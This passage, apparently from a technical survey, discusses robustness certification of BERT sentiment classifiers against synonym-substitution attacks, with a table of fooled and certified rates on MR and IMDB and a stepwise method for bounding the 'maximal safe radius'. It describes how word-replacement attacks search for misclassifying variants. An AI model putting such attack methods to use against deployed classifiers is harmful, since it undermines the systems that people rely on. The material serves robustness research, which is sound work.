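A region of BERT's token vectors covers only sentences with the same number of tokens. A verifier said to cover B(x), the set of allowed sentences, should therefore check that each sentence in the set falls inside one of its regions.

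### Bounds from both sides

Running an attack alongside a proof shows how many inputs remain undecided. If a method certifies 60 percent of inputs and an attack succeeds on 30 percent, counting misclassified inputs as successes, the remaining 10 percent are neither proven robust nor shown to be vulnerable.

Yang and colleagues closed this gap by limiting the number of replacements and testing every sentence they can produce. With m replaceable words, at most v choices for each and at most r replacements, there are at most C(m, r) · vʳ sentences to test. For a fixed r, this number grows only polynomially with the length of the text. The method works on unmodified BERT and covers synonyms with any number of tokens. MR in the table is a collection of film-review sentences.

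| Replacements allowed | MR, fooled | MR, certified | IMDB, fooled | IMDB, certified | Average time per IMDB certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 12.66% | 87.34% | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 25.91% | 74.09% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 56.5% | 43.5% | 38.48% | 61.52% | 1.8 hours |
| 4 | 67.5% | 32.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The two shares always add up to 100 percent because the search decides every case. Yang and colleagues say that they sampled 200 texts, which would make every share a multiple of 0.5 percent. Some of the IMDB figures are not multiples of 0.5 percent, so it is unclear how many reviews they cover.

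When the adversary can replace up to a quarter of the words, exhaustive search is impossible for IMDB. Only the upper bound remains, and it depends on the quality of the attack. With the same substitutes, TextFooler failed on 28.6 percent of the correctly classified reviews, while Yang and colleagues' attack failed on only 10.1 percent. Their attack keeps several promising versions of a text at each step and looks ahead to choose the next word to replace.

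Random testing does not supply the missing lower bound. Yang and colleagues also estimated the share of each review's variants that BERT classifies correctly, and it was above 90 percent for 90.66 percent of the reviews. The estimates have a statistical guarantee, but they describe random replacements. An adversary needs only one misclassified variant, and a review with 10³¹ variants has 10²⁹ of them even if BERT classifies 99 percent correctly.

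Sun and Ruan apply the two bounds to individual texts. They look for the smallest number of replacements that changes the prediction, which they call the maximal safe radius:

1. Test every way to replace one word. If the prediction never changes, one replacement is safe.
2. Combine the most damaging replacements until the prediction changes, then restore any words that did not need replacing. The number left is an upper bound.
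3. Repeat with every pair of words, then every group of three, until the search finds a sentence that changes the prediction.

For one Yelp review, the bounds on the "safe radius" were 1 and 9 after the first round and met at 3 in the third. The program can stop early and report the midpoint, but only the lower bound is guaranteed. After the first round, the midpoint would have been 5, with an error of up to 4. The final value also needs care, because a safe radius of 3 means three replacements can change the prediction and only two are certain to be safe.

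When the bounds meet quickly, the classifier is usually easy to fool, since the search ends when it finds a sentence that fools it. For BERT on MR, Sun and Ruan report that the average bounds met in the second round, so one or two replacements must have been enough to fool the classifier on most sentences. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, certified 60 percent of MR sentences against any two replacements. Both groups used the 12-layer BERT and exhaustive search. They trained or obtained their models separately, but the most obvious difference is that Yang and colleagues allowed five substitutes per word, while Sun and Ruan allowed 50.
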